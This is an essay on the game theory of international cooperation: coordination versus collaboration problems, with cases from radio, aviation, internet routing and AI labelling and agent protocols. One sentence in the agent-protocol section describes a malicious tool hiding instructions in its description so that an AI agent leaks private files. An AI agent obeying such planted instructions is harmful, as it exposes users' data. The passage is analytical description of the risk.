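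Eight cases are a small sample, and each contributor concentrated on the conjectures most relevant to their case. *(Re)discovering the continent* (2016), the opening chapter of a book by Koremenos, describes her broader test, which used a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. One team of coders recorded the problem behind each agreement and another recorded its provisions, so that neither could fit its answers to the other's. Agreements tended to hand disputes to a third party if states had incentives to cheat, as in a prisoner's dilemma, or might later go back on their promises, and tended not to otherwise. An intergovernmental organisation had a formal role in monitoring 63 percent of disarmament agreements, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements.

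These results support the link between temptation and enforcement, but only for agreements that states concluded. The sample would not include negotiations that collapsed because nobody could design a convincing inspection system.

Other researchers have given Stein's division less attention. *Can the Rational Design of International Institutions Solve Cooperation Problems?* (Toscano-Valle, Sianes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 21 quantitative articles on the conjectures. Only two examined enforcement problems, and none examined distribution problems. Ten supported the approach, and eleven combined it with other explanations. One article, on trade agreements, found that negotiators reuse dispute procedures from earlier treaties they worked on.

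An observer cannot safely infer the problem from a treaty's text. Koremenos (2011) pointed out in a conference paper that an agreement without formal inducements to comply may still have enforcement power, because other mechanisms can provide it. A treaty without penalties may therefore address a serious temptation to cheat, so the analyst has to look at what states want.

### Four questions for sorting a rule

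Together, these writers supply a practical test with four questions, which an analyst should ask about a particular rule and about each important state in turn.

| Question | If yes | If no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If all others comply, does a state gain by deviating? | The rule needs penalties or rewards | The state will comply once it knows that others will |
| Would it hide the deviation? | The rule needs verification | Others can see the breach and must decide how to answer it |
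| Are there several acceptable outcomes that states rank differently? | States need a forum for bargaining, and perhaps linked issues or a chance to revise the terms | There is little to bargain over |
| Does complying get cheaper as others comply? | The rule tends to spread once enough states adopt it | Each state needs a separate reason to comply |

Most of these games can be told apart by whether a state would gain by deviating and whether it would hide the deviation. A state that would gain and would hide it is in a collaboration problem. A state that would gain but has no need to hide expects the others to cooperate anyway, like the small state in the suasion game or the driver who refuses to swerve in chicken. A state that would gain nothing but might still deviate in secret is probably acting out of fear, which suggests an assurance game. It needs evidence that the others will comply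 more than it needs a threat. A state that would gain nothing and would deviate only openly, to push the others towards a different rule, is in a coordination problem.

Negotiations are likely to be more bitter when states prefer different outcomes. *(Re)discovering the continent* warns that scholars too often confuse coordination problems with distribution problems. Drivers choosing a side of the road have only a coordination problem. States dividing a salmon catch have a distribution problem, with no standard to match.

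A rule is more likely to attract members if it becomes more worthwhile to follow as other countries join. A country that adopts the common railway gauge gains more with each neighbour that has adopted it. But a country that limits its fishing gives up just as much when its neighbours do the same, and it may be more tempted to overfish as the stock recovers.

### Labels for AI-generated content

Governments that want people to recognise AI-generated pictures, video and text can require a label, such as a visible notice or a hidden mark that software can read. An international agreement on labels would contain at least two rules, one setting a common format and one requiring everyone to use it, and the test gives a different result for each.

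Choosing a common label format is a coordination problem with distributional conflict. If every other country's software reads one kind of mark, a government gains nothing by requiring a different one, because foreign websites would not recognise its companies' labels. It could not hide the difference either, since anyone who tried to read the mark would notice. Each country that adopts the format gives software firms more reason to support it, so complying gets cheaper. Governments may still disagree strongly over which format to adopt. A company whose design became the standard would avoid the cost of switching, and some governments might want a label to identify the person who made a picture while others objected on privacy grounds. The problem calls for a negotiating forum open to many states and a procedure for revising the format, but not for inspectors.

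The duty to label AI-generated videos, by contrast, is a collaboration problem for a government that wants to spread fake videos abroad. Even if all other governments enforced the duty, this government would gain by leaving the label off, and it would certainly hide what it had done. Widespread compliance makes cheating more rewarding, because viewers will probably be readier to take an unlabelled video for real when AI-generated videos are reliably labelled. An agreement would therefore need ways to detect unlabelled fakes, trace them to their source and penalise those responsible.

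Not every government faces that temptation. One that worries mainly about fraud against its own citizens might make companies label their output regardless of what other countries did. For that part of the duty, it is in a similar position to the free traders in the first payoff table, and an agreement would add little. The same government might still want an exemption for its intelligence services.

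A trade dispute over beef raised a similar difficulty. European governments restricted imports of American beef from cattle treated with hormones, and nobody could be sure whether they were protecting consumers or farmers. Koremenos and colleagues observed that labeling the beef and letting shoppers decide was an obvious solution, but that worries about monitoring the labels would frustrate it. Although a label is easy to design, it is hard to know whether unlabeled beef is really free of hormones.

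States can negotiate the two AI rules separately, but the temptation to break the duty can affect bargaining over the format, even though no state would gain by breaking the format once the others had adopted it. A mark embedded in an image may survive copying that removes a mark in the file's attached data. Governments that expect cheating will want a mark that is hard to remove, while governments that mainly want compatible software may prefer the cheapest one.

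## Objections to the division

An agreement on labelling AI-generated content would contain both of Stein's problems. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that nearly all international agreements are similarly mixed, and that asking which game an issue resembles is misleading.

### Bargaining before enforcement

Fearon argues that there are almost always many ways to write a treaty and that states prefer different versions, so they have to bargain over the terms before they can cooperate. Under most treaties, some party could also gain by breaking the agreement, so the parties then have to monitor and enforce it. If both observations are right, states face a bargaining problem and then an enforcement problem in arms control, trade and environmental protection alike. Fearon allows for a very few exceptions, such as air traffic control guidelines,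 which largely enforce themselves.

The record of trade talks supports his emphasis on bargaining, since cheating did not hold up either the Kennedy Round of tariff negotiations or the later Uruguay Round. In the Kennedy Round, governments made the decisive concessions in May 1967, just before the American president's authority to negotiate expired. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let three such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies.

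Fearon also built a model in which the two stages affect each other. Suppose two states can choose between two deals. Each year, a deal is worth 1 to the state it favours and 0 to the other, while having no deal is worth −5 to each. Both states would rather have either deal than none, but each holds out for the one it prefers.

If the states discount the future at 10 percent a year, the better deal is worth 1/0.1 = 10 more than the worse one over the long run. A state loses 5 for each year it holds out instead of accepting the worse deal, so waiting is worthwhile only if the other state gives in at a rate of at least 0.5 a year, since 0.5 × 10 = 5. A state that gives in at this rate would hold out for two years on average if the other never gave in. In equilibrium both states give in at this rate, so the combined rate is 1 a year and the average wait is one year. At a discount rate of 5 percent,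 the better deal is worth 20 more and each state needs to give in at a rate of only 0.25 a year, so the average wait doubles.

Now suppose a state that breaks the deal gains 20 a year until the other notices. Cooperation then ends for good, and each state again loses 5 a year. The state with the worse deal has more reason to cheat because it has less to lose. With a discount rate of r, it will comply if the other would notice cheating within ln(25/20)/r years.

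| Discount rate | Average wait for a deal | Longest delay in noticing cheating that the deal can survive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 6 months | 13 months |
| 10% | 1 year | 2.2 years |
| 5% | 2 years | 4.5 years |
| 2% | 5 years | 11 years |

States that care a lot about the future (bottom row) could keep a deal even if cheating took a decade to detect, but they would take five years on average to reach it. Snidal had predicted this effect in bargaining over standards but thought it would usually be small.

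The result assumes that only two deals are possible. Real negotiators can propose compromises, and Fearon acknowledged that bargaining theory gives no clear answer about whether patience still causes delay when compromise is possible. One side may also give in at once. His evidence is suggestive at best. Russia and Japan have disputed the Kuril Islands, whose ownership would matter indefinitely, for decades, while governments quickly agree on brief joint interventions in currency markets. This contrast fits the model, but the two kinds of dispute differ in many other ways, and Fearon did not directly measure how much the governments cared about the future.

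Stein could answer that he already allowed for states preferring different outcomes in a coordination problem. A better reply is that bargaining and enforcement can differ greatly in difficulty. Governments have to negotiate both a radio standard and a missile limit, but only the missile limit needs satellite monitoring afterwards. Fearon himself granted that bargaining and enforcement problems take different forms in different areas. Koremenos and colleagues score enforcement and distribution separately, which accommodates Fearon's point and still predicts different institutions for different cases. *Interactions*, a chapter of an introductory textbook on world politics, similarly teaches that political interactions usually involve both cooperation and bargaining to varying degrees. After Fearon, it makes little sense to classify arms control as a single game, but one can still ask how much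 a state would gain by secretly breaking a particular limit.

### Power and the choice among outcomes

Stephen Krasner accepted the division but thought that scholars had paid too much attention to cheating. In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), he examined fields such as broadcasting and telecommunications and concluded that governments there were disagreeing about which point on the Pareto frontier to choose. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes from which no state can gain unless another loses. Once states are on it, better information or monitoring cannot produce further common gains. Krasner argued that the states' interests and relative power explain which of them get their way.

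One way to define power in Fearon's model is to say that the more powerful state is the one that loses less by having no deal. In a second version of the model, each state knows its own yearly loss from having no deal, but knows only that the other's is between 1 and 2. Each state's preferred deal is again worth 1 a year to it, and the other deal 0. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a state whose loss is 1.2 will hold out for up to 11 years, while a state whose loss is 1.8 will give in after about 14 months. If these two negotiate, the first gets its preferred deal after about 14 months. Both would have been better off agreeing to that deal at the start, but neither knew the other's loss.

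In negotiations among more than two states, power also includes the ability to go ahead without a holdout. When Britain stalled the talks on the Single European Act, the treaty that set out to complete Europe's common market, the French and German leaders repeatedly suggested that they might form their own free trade area.

Sebenius (1992), in *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation*, thought Krasner had documented the conflicts persuasively but had not shown that the results lay on the frontier, meaning that no other arrangement would have been better for everyone. Sebenius doubted that they did, given the strife and inefficiency in international telecommunications at the time.

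Even the choice of a standard can raise a question of enforcement. *All or Nothing* (Urpelainen, 2009) explains how bargaining over standards can be wasteful. Each government would like the others to adopt its existing domestic standard, which would spare its own firms the cost of changing. The standards often differ so much in design that no blend of them works well. Governments may then use threats to impose their own standards, or water down the agreement until everyone can accept it. Suppose each of two states gets 1 if both adopt its standard, 0 if both adopt the other's, and ¼ if they compromise. A coin toss would be worth ½ to each on average, twice as much as the compromise. But the loser might prefer to reopen the dispute, so the states would need some way to make the result binding.

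Timing can matter as well as power. Urpelainen studied attempts by the United States and the European Union to harmonise their rules on chemicals through the OECD. They agreed to accept each other's test data, but not each other's procedures for companies to notify regulators about new chemicals. He attributed the difference to how incompatible their domestic institutions had already become. Governments have less to disagree about if they settle a standard before building their own rules around rival versions.

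None of this undermines the distinction between cheating and choosing, which Krasner needed in order to claim that communications disputes were about the choice. His point counts against the more optimistic conclusion that coordination problems are easy because the resulting rules enforce themselves. A weak state may comply for decades with a standard it never wanted because leaving would be worse.

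### Relative gains

Stein's two dilemmas require states to share an interest or an aversion. Joseph Grieco, one of the realist scholars who emphasise power and insecurity in world politics, thought that this requirement often fails. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), he argued that scholars who were hopeful about international institutions had misunderstood what anarchy does to states. Those scholars worried about cheating, but realists also worry about relative gains, meaning how much a state gains compared with its partners. With no government to protect it, a state has to consider that a partner may become an enemy and use its larger share of the benefits against it. A state might therefore turn down a deal that would benefit it, even if it were certain that the other side would comply. Grieco pointed out that Stein had acknowledged assuming that states look only at their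 own returns.

Suppose a deal would give state A 3 and state B 6, and that A cares only about how its gain compares with the average gain of the other states. If A and B are the only states, A would end up 3 behind, so it would refuse. If there are three more states that gain nothing from the deal, the average gain of the other four is 6/4 = 1.5, so A would end up 1.5 ahead and would accept. If A refused, B might also make the deal with another state.

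In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) used this kind of reasoning to answer the realists. He agreed that relative gains impede cooperation between two states and help justify treating anarchy as a prisoner's dilemma. But he found that they matter much less if the states' own returns do not already form a prisoner's dilemma, and less still with more than two competitors. If so, agreements that solve coordination problems should suffer less from rivalry than those that solve collaboration problems.

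Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions had allowed him to avoid the realist argument. Snidal replied with a further proof, which did not depend on the disputed assumptions, that the effect of relative gains shrinks as the number of states grows. *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993) contains the exchange, along with Robert Powell's defense of his own model. Snidal's argument is the stronger one for agreements among many states of similar weight. His reply is less reassuring about frontier AI, because the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else and he accepted that relative gains may shape cooperation when a few states are central.

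It is also hard to tell from states' behavior how much they care about relative gains. In *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), the political scientist Steven Miller draws on Powell to argue that the two camps use the same simple game and differ only in what they assume about states' preferences. He also reports Powell's argument that both camps mistake an effect for a cause. A state that lives next to a strong army with good offensive weapons has reason to watch every difference in growth, while a state with secure borders can largely ignore them. Concern for relative gains is thus an effect of the threat a state faces, and it may fade if the threat does.

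Fearon argued that such a concern would block a deal only under two conditions. The states must be unable to promise convincingly not to use their gains against each other later, and they must be unable to divide the benefits in a way that leaves their bargaining power unchanged. In the example, B could transfer 1.5 to A, leaving each with 4.5. Fearon complained that realists had not explained why states could not make such transfers. He also found little evidence of the concern in Grieco's study of American and European trade negotiations, in which each side bargained hard for advantage but military danger did not seem to be at issue.

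Where both conditions hold, the threat of retaliation also deters little, because a cheater may have become too strong to punish. Miller argues that, in the extreme case, a game in which one side can eliminate the other is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Inspectors are of little use if they report a violation only after it has become decisive.

### High compliance and shallow agreements

Some legal scholars think that students of international politics worry too much about cheating. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that governments would not spend so much time negotiating treaties unless they expected the treaties to constrain all parties. They belong to what became known as the managerial school, which holds that states generally keep their agreements for reasons that have little to do with enforcement. If they are right, Stein's collaboration regimes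 need penalties less than the prisoner's dilemma suggests.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). As Fearon summarises their argument, states make agreements only as deep as they expect to be able to enforce. Two states that each plan to build ten warships could sign a limit of twelve and comply perfectly without inspections. A limit of four would give both a reason to cheat, and they might never sign it. Existing treaties are therefore a biased sample, and good compliance with them is weak evidence of how states would behave under more demanding ones. In support, Downs and his colleagues argued that American and Soviet arms agreements had not dramatically changed either side's arms policies.

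Their argument suggests another reason why American officials found no secret construction of forbidden missiles under SALT. The limits may have mostly required what the two governments were willing to do anyway.

Fearon's own model similarly implies that states have no reason to bargain seriously over a deal if they expect that nobody could enforce it. Scholars who study only serious negotiations will therefore find few worries about cheating. For example, Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne found little evidence that fear of broken promises hampered the 1978 Bonn summit on economic policy, but governments that distrusted one another more might not have attempted such a bargain. Fearon recognised that the same bias weakens his evidence from trade rounds.

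Fearon nevertheless thought that Downs and his colleagues had left out a step in their argument. If the difficulty of enforcement were keeping states from deep and valuable cooperation, their leaders ought to be unhappy about it and looking for better ways to monitor one another. He suggested that scholars study a whole issue over time, including the periods without negotiations, to see whether leaders behaved this way.

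Early Cold War arms control offers some evidence for each side of the debate. In the 1950s, the American government said that it could not trust disarmament without inspections on Soviet soil, which Moscow refused. The SALT negotiations began after reconnaissance satellites made it possible to count launchers from above. Yet several historians of the earlier period conclude that monitoring was a secondary concern for important American officials, who believed that an arms build-up served the country better. During the SALT talks, the main disputes were over which missiles to count and how many each country could have.

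The dispute remains open because the two camps often look at different agreements. A high compliance rate is good evidence that a particular rule needs little enforcement, but poor evidence about a stricter rule on the same subject. For instance, if all frontier developers complied with an agreement to publish a safety policy, governments would learn very little about whether those developers would comply with an agreement to stop training.

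### Inferring what states want

Oye and the other contributors to a volume on cooperation chose to "treat national preferences as sovereign" and left others to explain where states' rankings of outcomes come from. Fearon complained that the theory gives no guidance on assigning these rankings, and that most of the explanation lies in the analyst's arguments about what the payoffs are.

An analyst can reason in a circle by seeing two states fail to agree, inferring that they did not want an agreement, and then using that inference to explain the failure. A situation in which the parties have no mutual interest in cooperating is called Deadlock. Oye advised scholars who observe conflict to consider Deadlock before asking why states had missed a chance to cooperate. The advice is sensible, but a failed negotiation looks much the same whether the parties had nothing to agree on or were holding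 out for better terms.

American arms policy in the 1950s shows how much the difference can matter. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded that most American officials preferred an unconstrained arms race to any agreement they could conceivably reach with the Soviet Union, which would make the situation Deadlock. Fearon read the same years as a contest of endurance. In June 1955, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote in a memo that the Soviet bloc's economy could not keep matching American military output indefinitely. He thought this gave the United States bargaining power that it should not give up for little in return. In Fearon's reading, Dulles believed the arms race was costly but expected the Soviet Union to back down first.

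The memo is better evidence than the failed talks because it records Dulles's reasoning independently of their result. But it does not settle the matter, because Fearon also reports that Dulles was more interested in using arms talks to win over public opinion than in reaching an agreement, as one would expect of an official in Deadlock. Analysts can reduce the circularity by writing down each state's ranking before they look at the outcome, and by drawing on budgets, internal papers and domestic interests. Public statements are less reliable, since a government may feign indifference to a deal to get better terms, or enthusiasm to get credit for peacemaking.

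Negotiations can also change the rankings. Sebenius argued that payoff tables leave out the parties' uncertainty about their own and others' payoffs, and what they learn while they talk. He was interested in networks of experts who share beliefs about a problem. Such experts can change which deals governments think possible, sometimes by persuading them that a danger is worse than they had supposed. Officials may also bring in new issues halfway through. A table filled in before the talks would then no longer describe the situation.

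In Stein's quarantine example, the discoveries that changed what states wanted came largely from outside the conferences. If the talks themselves change what states want, a government cannot work out which game it is in and then choose an institution to match. It may need a forum where officials and experts can meet before anyone knows whether the problem calls for inspectors. The practical remedy is to repeat the analysis as the talks go on. This makes the division more useful for deciding what to put in a draft than for predicting a negotiation.

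### One issue, several problems

Negotiations over nuclear testing show what remains of the division after these objections. By July 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union had bargained for six years over a ban on all tests. They could not agree on how many inspections the Soviet Union would allow on its territory or how the inspectors would work. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev feared that the inspectors would spy, and told the American envoy Averell Harriman that nobody can stop a mouse from going for cheese. The two governments then settled for a treaty that did not ban underground tests.

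Asking whether nuclear testing was a coordination problem or a collaboration problem would have helped the negotiators little, but its parts were easier to classify. The ban on tests in the atmosphere was a collaboration problem in which each side could easily detect the other's explosions and resume its own tests in reply. Fearon called this treaty self-enforcing, which it was in Telser's sense but not in Stein's, because a state that tested alone would not have hurt itself at once. A ban on underground tests needed inspections, and agreeing on their terms was a separate bargaining problem. The two governments concluded the part that they could verify from a distance, much as Downs and his colleagues would have expected, and their compliance with it did not show whether either would have honoured a ban on underground tests.

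## Telecommunications, aviation and internet rules as models

Radio, air travel and the internet depend on technical rules that nearly every country follows, and advocates of international AI rules often cite the bodies that maintain them as models. All three look like coordination regimes, since a transmitter, an aircraft or a network is of little use if it cannot work with everyone else's. But each also includes some duties that burden whoever carries them out more than they benefit them, and compliance with those duties has been much worse without enforcement.

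### Radio frequencies

Countries founded the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) in 1865 to connect their telegraph networks, and it is now a UN agency with 194 member states. Its Radio Regulations, a binding treaty, divide the radio spectrum into bands for particular uses, such as broadcasting, air traffic and satellite navigation. If two strong signals share a frequency in the same place, listeners may hear neither. So a broadcaster that ignores the rules usually spoils its own signal as well as its neighbour's, which makes the rules self-enforcing in Stein's sense.

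*Why Nations Cooperate* explains that states could take any free frequency within each band and register it with an ITU board. Stein regarded this as successful preemption, because states generally respected earlier claims. They also tolerated some rule-breaking. The Soviet Union looked for unused shortwave frequencies and filled them with propaganda, and nobody challenged it.

As the number of states grew, the radio bands became crowded. Developing countries that arrived late also wanted frequencies, and for some of them, having none replaced having a jammed one as the worst outcome. Suppose two states want the same frequency and each can either claim it full time or hold back. Stein's account implies that a state's ranking of the results changes, on a scale where 4 is the best.

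| Outcome for a state | Other frequencies are free | The bands are full |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It has the frequency to itself | 4 | 4 |
| The two states share the hours | 3 | 3 |
| The other state has the frequency to itself | 2 | 1 |
| Both broadcast and drown each other out | 1 | 2 |

Swapping just the bottom two rows turns chicken into the prisoner's dilemma. When other frequencies are free, a state does best to give way if the other state insists on claiming the frequency. Once the bands are full, it does best to claim the frequency whatever the other state does.

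If only the newcomer's ranking has changed, the newcomer broadcasts whatever the established station does, and the established station does best to give way. Stein thought that some latecomers were hoping for this. If both rankings have changed, both states broadcast and neither is heard. The latecomers therefore called for "planning", meaning an agreed division of frequencies instead of first come, first served. They got part of what they wanted in satellite communications in 1988, when ITU members agreed on a plan that reserved at least one orbital position for every country, including those without satellites.

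The ITU has recently faced a different kind of breach, interference with the satellite navigation signals that aircraft and ships rely on. Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Lithuania complained to the Radio Regulations Board, a body of 12 members elected by the ITU's member states. ITU's *Harmful Interference to Radio Navigation Satellite Service* records the board's conclusions. At its first meeting of 2025, the board noted that measurements had traced the source to Russian territory. In July it noted that Russia was causing the interference deliberately to protect its own infrastructure, presumably against drones that steer by satellite. The board answered that a war between two countries could not justify endangering the lives and infrastructure of others.

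The board cannot fine a member or shut down its transmitters. It urged Russia to stop, offered to arrange meetings and had the ITU publish its findings online. Russian and Lithuanian officials met in March 2026, but by then the interference had spread to mobile phone services in some areas, and Latvia had received no reply to its reports.

Jordan and Egypt had more success with a similar complaint against Israel. Israel at first said it had found no source matching the descriptions, but the ITU brought the three governments together in July 2025. Israel then agreed to transmit only against an imminent and verifiable threat to life or critical infrastructure, and for no more than 15 minutes at a time. By November the board had heard of no further complaints. The two cases suggest that the ITU can help governments that are willing to settle but has little leverage over one that is not.

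Russia did lose its bid for a seat on the same board at the ITU in November 2026. The Moscow Times' *Russia Loses UN Telecoms Agency Leadership Vote* (2026) reports that Russia received 58 votes, against 111 for Azerbaijan's candidate and 70 for Kazakhstan's. Russia also failed to win a place on the ITU's 48-member council. This is weak evidence that states punish jamming, because Ukraine's ambassador linked the result to Russia's aggression, and Russia had already lost elections at the World Health Organization and the UN Human Rights Council.

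Stein's claim that a state hurts only itself by breaking a coordination rule assumes that the state wants the shared system to work. A broadcaster does, because it wants an audience. A state that jams navigation signals wants them to fail, at least near its own refineries and bases, so the damage does not deter it. Its neighbours can locate the source of the jamming, but that does not make the state stop.

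### Aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards for international flights under a convention that states signed in 1944. As Stein describes its language rule, every control centre that handles these flights must have enough English-speakers on duty to direct pilots who do not know the local language. Pilots and controllers may use another language if they share one. A Mexican pilot may speak Spanish to a controller in Madrid, and a pilot who never leaves French airspace needs only French. Pilots and controllers both want to understand each other, so neither side gains by refusing to use a common language.

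Choosing English for aviation was easier than ensuring that pilots and controllers spoke it well, because training is expensive. In 1996, a Kazakh cargo plane collided with a Saudi airliner near Delhi, killing 349 people. Indian investigators cited the Kazakh crew's poor English among the causes. A state that saves money on training puts other countries' passengers at risk as well as its own. In 2003, ICAO adopted a minimum proficiency level, with tests, to apply from March 2008. Many states were not ready, and ICAO gave them until 2011.

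The 1944 convention also lets a state depart from a standard if it notifies ICAO of the difference, and ICAO then tells the other members. This works well for formats. China, for example, assigns cruising altitudes in metres, whereas most of the world uses feet. The difference does little harm because foreign crews know about it before they take off and carry a conversion table.

Notification works less well for the duty to supervise airlines. A government with too few qualified inspectors may not know how far it falls short, and it has little reason to report the shortfall if it does. Passengers and foreign regulators cannot easily see the problem either. ICAO relied largely on governments' assurances until the 1990s, and in 1999 it began regular, compulsory safety audits of its members.

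Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes how enforcement works in aviation. ICAO audits governments, including their legislation, but not airlines. It publishes the results of safety audits and shares those of security audits only among member states. Members can suspend the voting power of a state that does not comply, and they are all supposed to close their airspace to any airline that breaks the rules. The International Maritime Organization, which sets standards for shipping, has weaker powers. Its audits became compulsory only in 2016, and it has no procedure for settling disputes.

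Much of the pressure on governments comes from the United States. The 1944 convention obliges a state to recognise another's safety certificates only if the standards behind them meet ICAO's minimum. Since 1992, the US Federal Aviation Administration has assessed foreign regulators against that minimum. If a regulator fails, its country's airlines may keep their existing flights to the United States, under closer inspection, but may not add new ones. American airlines may not sell seats on the existing flights as their own.

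The US Federal Aviation Administration downgraded Mexico's aviation safety rating in May 2021, just as travel was recovering from the pandemic. Mexican airlines could not add flights to their most important foreign market, while their American competitors could. Mexico changed its aviation law, strengthened its regulator, and regained the top rating in September 2023.

Exclusion works in aviation because an American restriction on Mexican airlines protects American passengers even if Mexico does nothing. It also denies Mexico something valuable without disturbing anyone else's air service. Exclusion would not have worked for the polluted river in the earlier example, where leaving Germany out would have defeated the purpose. The countries around the Baltic have no comparable way to withhold radio from Russia.

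Fear of penalties only partly explains safer flying. Governments and airlines want to avoid crashes anyway, and many states fail audits because they lack money and trained staff. ICAO therefore offers technical help along with its audits, and its rules for no-blame accident investigation let states learn from one another's mistakes. An audit may mainly show a poor country that wants safe airlines what to fix, but the threat to airlines' routes probably matters more to a government that is reluctant to pay for safety.

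### Internet standards

The internet developed with very little agreement among states. Its technical standards come mainly from the Internet Engineering Task Force, a group of engineers, many of whom work for technology companies. Anyone may take part, and the standards are free and voluntary. Network operators follow them because a network that uses incompatible protocols cannot exchange data with the rest.

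In the 1980s, many governments backed a rival to the internet's standards called OSI, which the International Organization for Standardization had developed. From 1990, the US government required its agencies to buy equipment that supported OSI. But by then a growing number of computers already used the internet's standards, software for them was cheap and widely available, and each new user gave others a reason to join. The US government dropped the requirement in 1995, and although it was a large buyer, it had not been able to move everyone to another equilibrium by starting on its own.

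The same force makes it hard to improve a standard once everyone uses it. Every device on the internet needs a numerical address, and IPv4, the version of the Internet Protocol in general use since 1983, has only about 4.3 billion of them. In the 1990s, engineers published a replacement, IPv6, with vastly more addresses. The central pool of unassigned IPv4 addresses ran out in 2011, but Google's measurements still show only about half of its users reaching it over IPv6.

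IPv4 and IPv6 do not work together directly, so a network that adopts IPv6 has to keep running IPv4 to reach everyone who has not. It pays for both, and the main saving comes only when almost everyone else has switched. Meanwhile, operators can let many devices share one IPv4 address. This is an assurance game with thousands of players, since nearly all would be better off after a complete switch but few gain by going first. The railways of the American South solved a similar problem by converting their track over two days. The internet's forerunner, ARPANET, changed protocols on 1 January 1983, but it connected only a few hundred computers and the US Defense Department ran it, whereas nobody can now set such a date for the whole internet.

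IPv6 adoption has been faster where adopters themselves benefit. India's largest mobile networks grew after IPv4 addresses had become scarce, so they had good reason to use IPv6 from the start, and India is well ahead of the world average. Governments can also order their own agencies to switch. In 2020, the White House told federal agencies to run 80 percent of the devices on their networks on IPv6 alone by the end of the 2025 fiscal year.

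Routing security is closer to a prisoner's dilemma. Networks announce to one another which addresses they can reach, and for most of the internet's history they accepted these announcements without checking them. In February 2008, Pakistan's state telecoms company tried to block YouTube inside the country by announcing a false route to it. The false route spread to networks abroad, which accepted it, and YouTube went offline for much of the world for about two hours.

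As a remedy, the holder of an address block can publish a signed record of which network may announce it, and other networks can check announcements against these records and reject any that conflict. By 2024, holders had published records for just over half of all IPv4 routes. Publishing a record takes little work and protects the holder, but checking announcements takes more work, and much of the benefit goes to the networks that someone might impersonate.

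Suppose that checking routes costs a network 4 units, saves it 1 and saves each of ten other networks 0.5. A network that checks alone loses 3. If all eleven check, each gains 1 from its own checks and 5 from the others', for a net gain of 2. Each would still do better by stopping, since it would save 4 and lose only 1. Many of the largest carriers now reject false routes anyway, perhaps because they have more customers to protect and their failures attract more attention. Small networks have less reason to check, and no international body inspects them.

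### Protocols for AI agents

The nearest equivalent in AI is the set of protocols that connect AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using other software. An agent that books travel, for example, has to work with a calendar, an airline's website and a payment service. Without a common protocol, developers need a separate connection for each pairing of an AI application and a tool, so 10 applications and 100 tools need 1,000 connections. With a common protocol, each application and tool has to implement it only once, for a total of 110 implementations.

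Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data, in November 2024. Its competitors could have promoted their own standards, but OpenAI announced support in March 2025 and Google followed in April. The Chinese companies Alibaba and Baidu also adopted it that spring, although no agreement between Washington and Beijing required them to. By December 2025, Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public servers using the protocol and 97 million monthly downloads of its software development kits. Downloads overstate the number of users, because automated systems fetch the same software repeatedly, but adoption was clearly fast.

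In April 2025, Google published a companion standard, Agent2Agent, which lets agents from different companies pass tasks to one another. IBM merged its competing protocol into Google's within months. Google handed Agent2Agent to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. In December 2025, Anthropic gave its protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block had set up. Companies thus govern both standards, and governments have no formal vote.

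Giving a protocol to a neutral host helps it spread, because companies that build products around it have less reason to worry that a rival will later change the terms. The companies that wrote the early versions still have an advantage, because they chose the design and latecomers have to adapt to it, much as Dutch and Baden engineers had to accept Stephenson's gauge.

The protocols' safety features are unlikely to spread as easily as the format. An agent reads the descriptions that tools supply, and a malicious tool can hide instructions there that lead the agent to leak private files. The 2025 versions of the Model Context Protocol specified how to check who is allowed to connect but left the check optional. A developer who skips it still has a tool that works with every agent, while users bear much of the risk. An agreement on agents would probably have to concentrate on safety requirements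 such as this check, since companies have already agreed on a format without help.

Governments are taking more interest in AI standards. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) describes a three-week ITU conference in Doha in November 2026, where 179 member states agreed to promote the secure and interoperable use of AI, support international standards for it, and help developing countries build the skills to benefit from it. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that the ITU's closing announcement left questions about its own role in internet governance unresolved. If the ITU wrote its own agent protocol now, it would face the same difficulty that OSI did. It could do more good by giving countries without large AI companies a say in the next version of existing protocols.

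### Proposals to copy these bodies

The literature review *International AI Institutions* counts 49 proposals for new AI institutions and discusses existing bodies such as ICAO and the ITU. It also cites a proposal by the legal scholar Jacob Turner to learn from ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates the internet's domain names. States do not run ICANN, but a committee of 179 governments advises it.

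As the Carnegie Endowment presents it, the case for copying ICAO is that AI companies, like airlines, operate across borders and benefit from compatible rules. Common rules would also stop companies from moving to the country with the weakest rules, and keep strict countries from losing business to lax ones. Compatibility comes from coordination, but the other two benefits need enforcement, because a country that attracts companies with lax rules gains from keeping them.

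In 2023, Robert Trager, a political scientist at Oxford, and his co-authors proposed borrowing aviation's method of enforcement. An International AI Organization would certify governments rather than companies, checking whether each one oversaw its AI developers properly. Member states would refuse to import goods made with AI from countries that failed certification, and could withhold specialised chips from them. Like the American restrictions on foreign airlines, this would give governments a commercial reason to hire inspectors.

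The Carnegie Endowment has three objections to copying ICAO. Aviation is a single industry, whereas AI is used in almost all of them, so medical AI and AI in aircraft need different standards from different experts. Governments run ICAO, but private companies dominate AI development and would need a formal role. And ICAO depends on a treaty with nearly universal membership, which would be hard to negotiate while the United States and China are rivals. The Carnegie Endowment therefore prefers several overlapping institutions, and wants existing agencies to learn enough about AI to set rules in their own fields. It also suggests that countries report their AI regulations to an international clearing house, possibly at the ITU. This would resemble ICAO's system for filing differences and have the same weakness, since a government can report a law it does not enforce.

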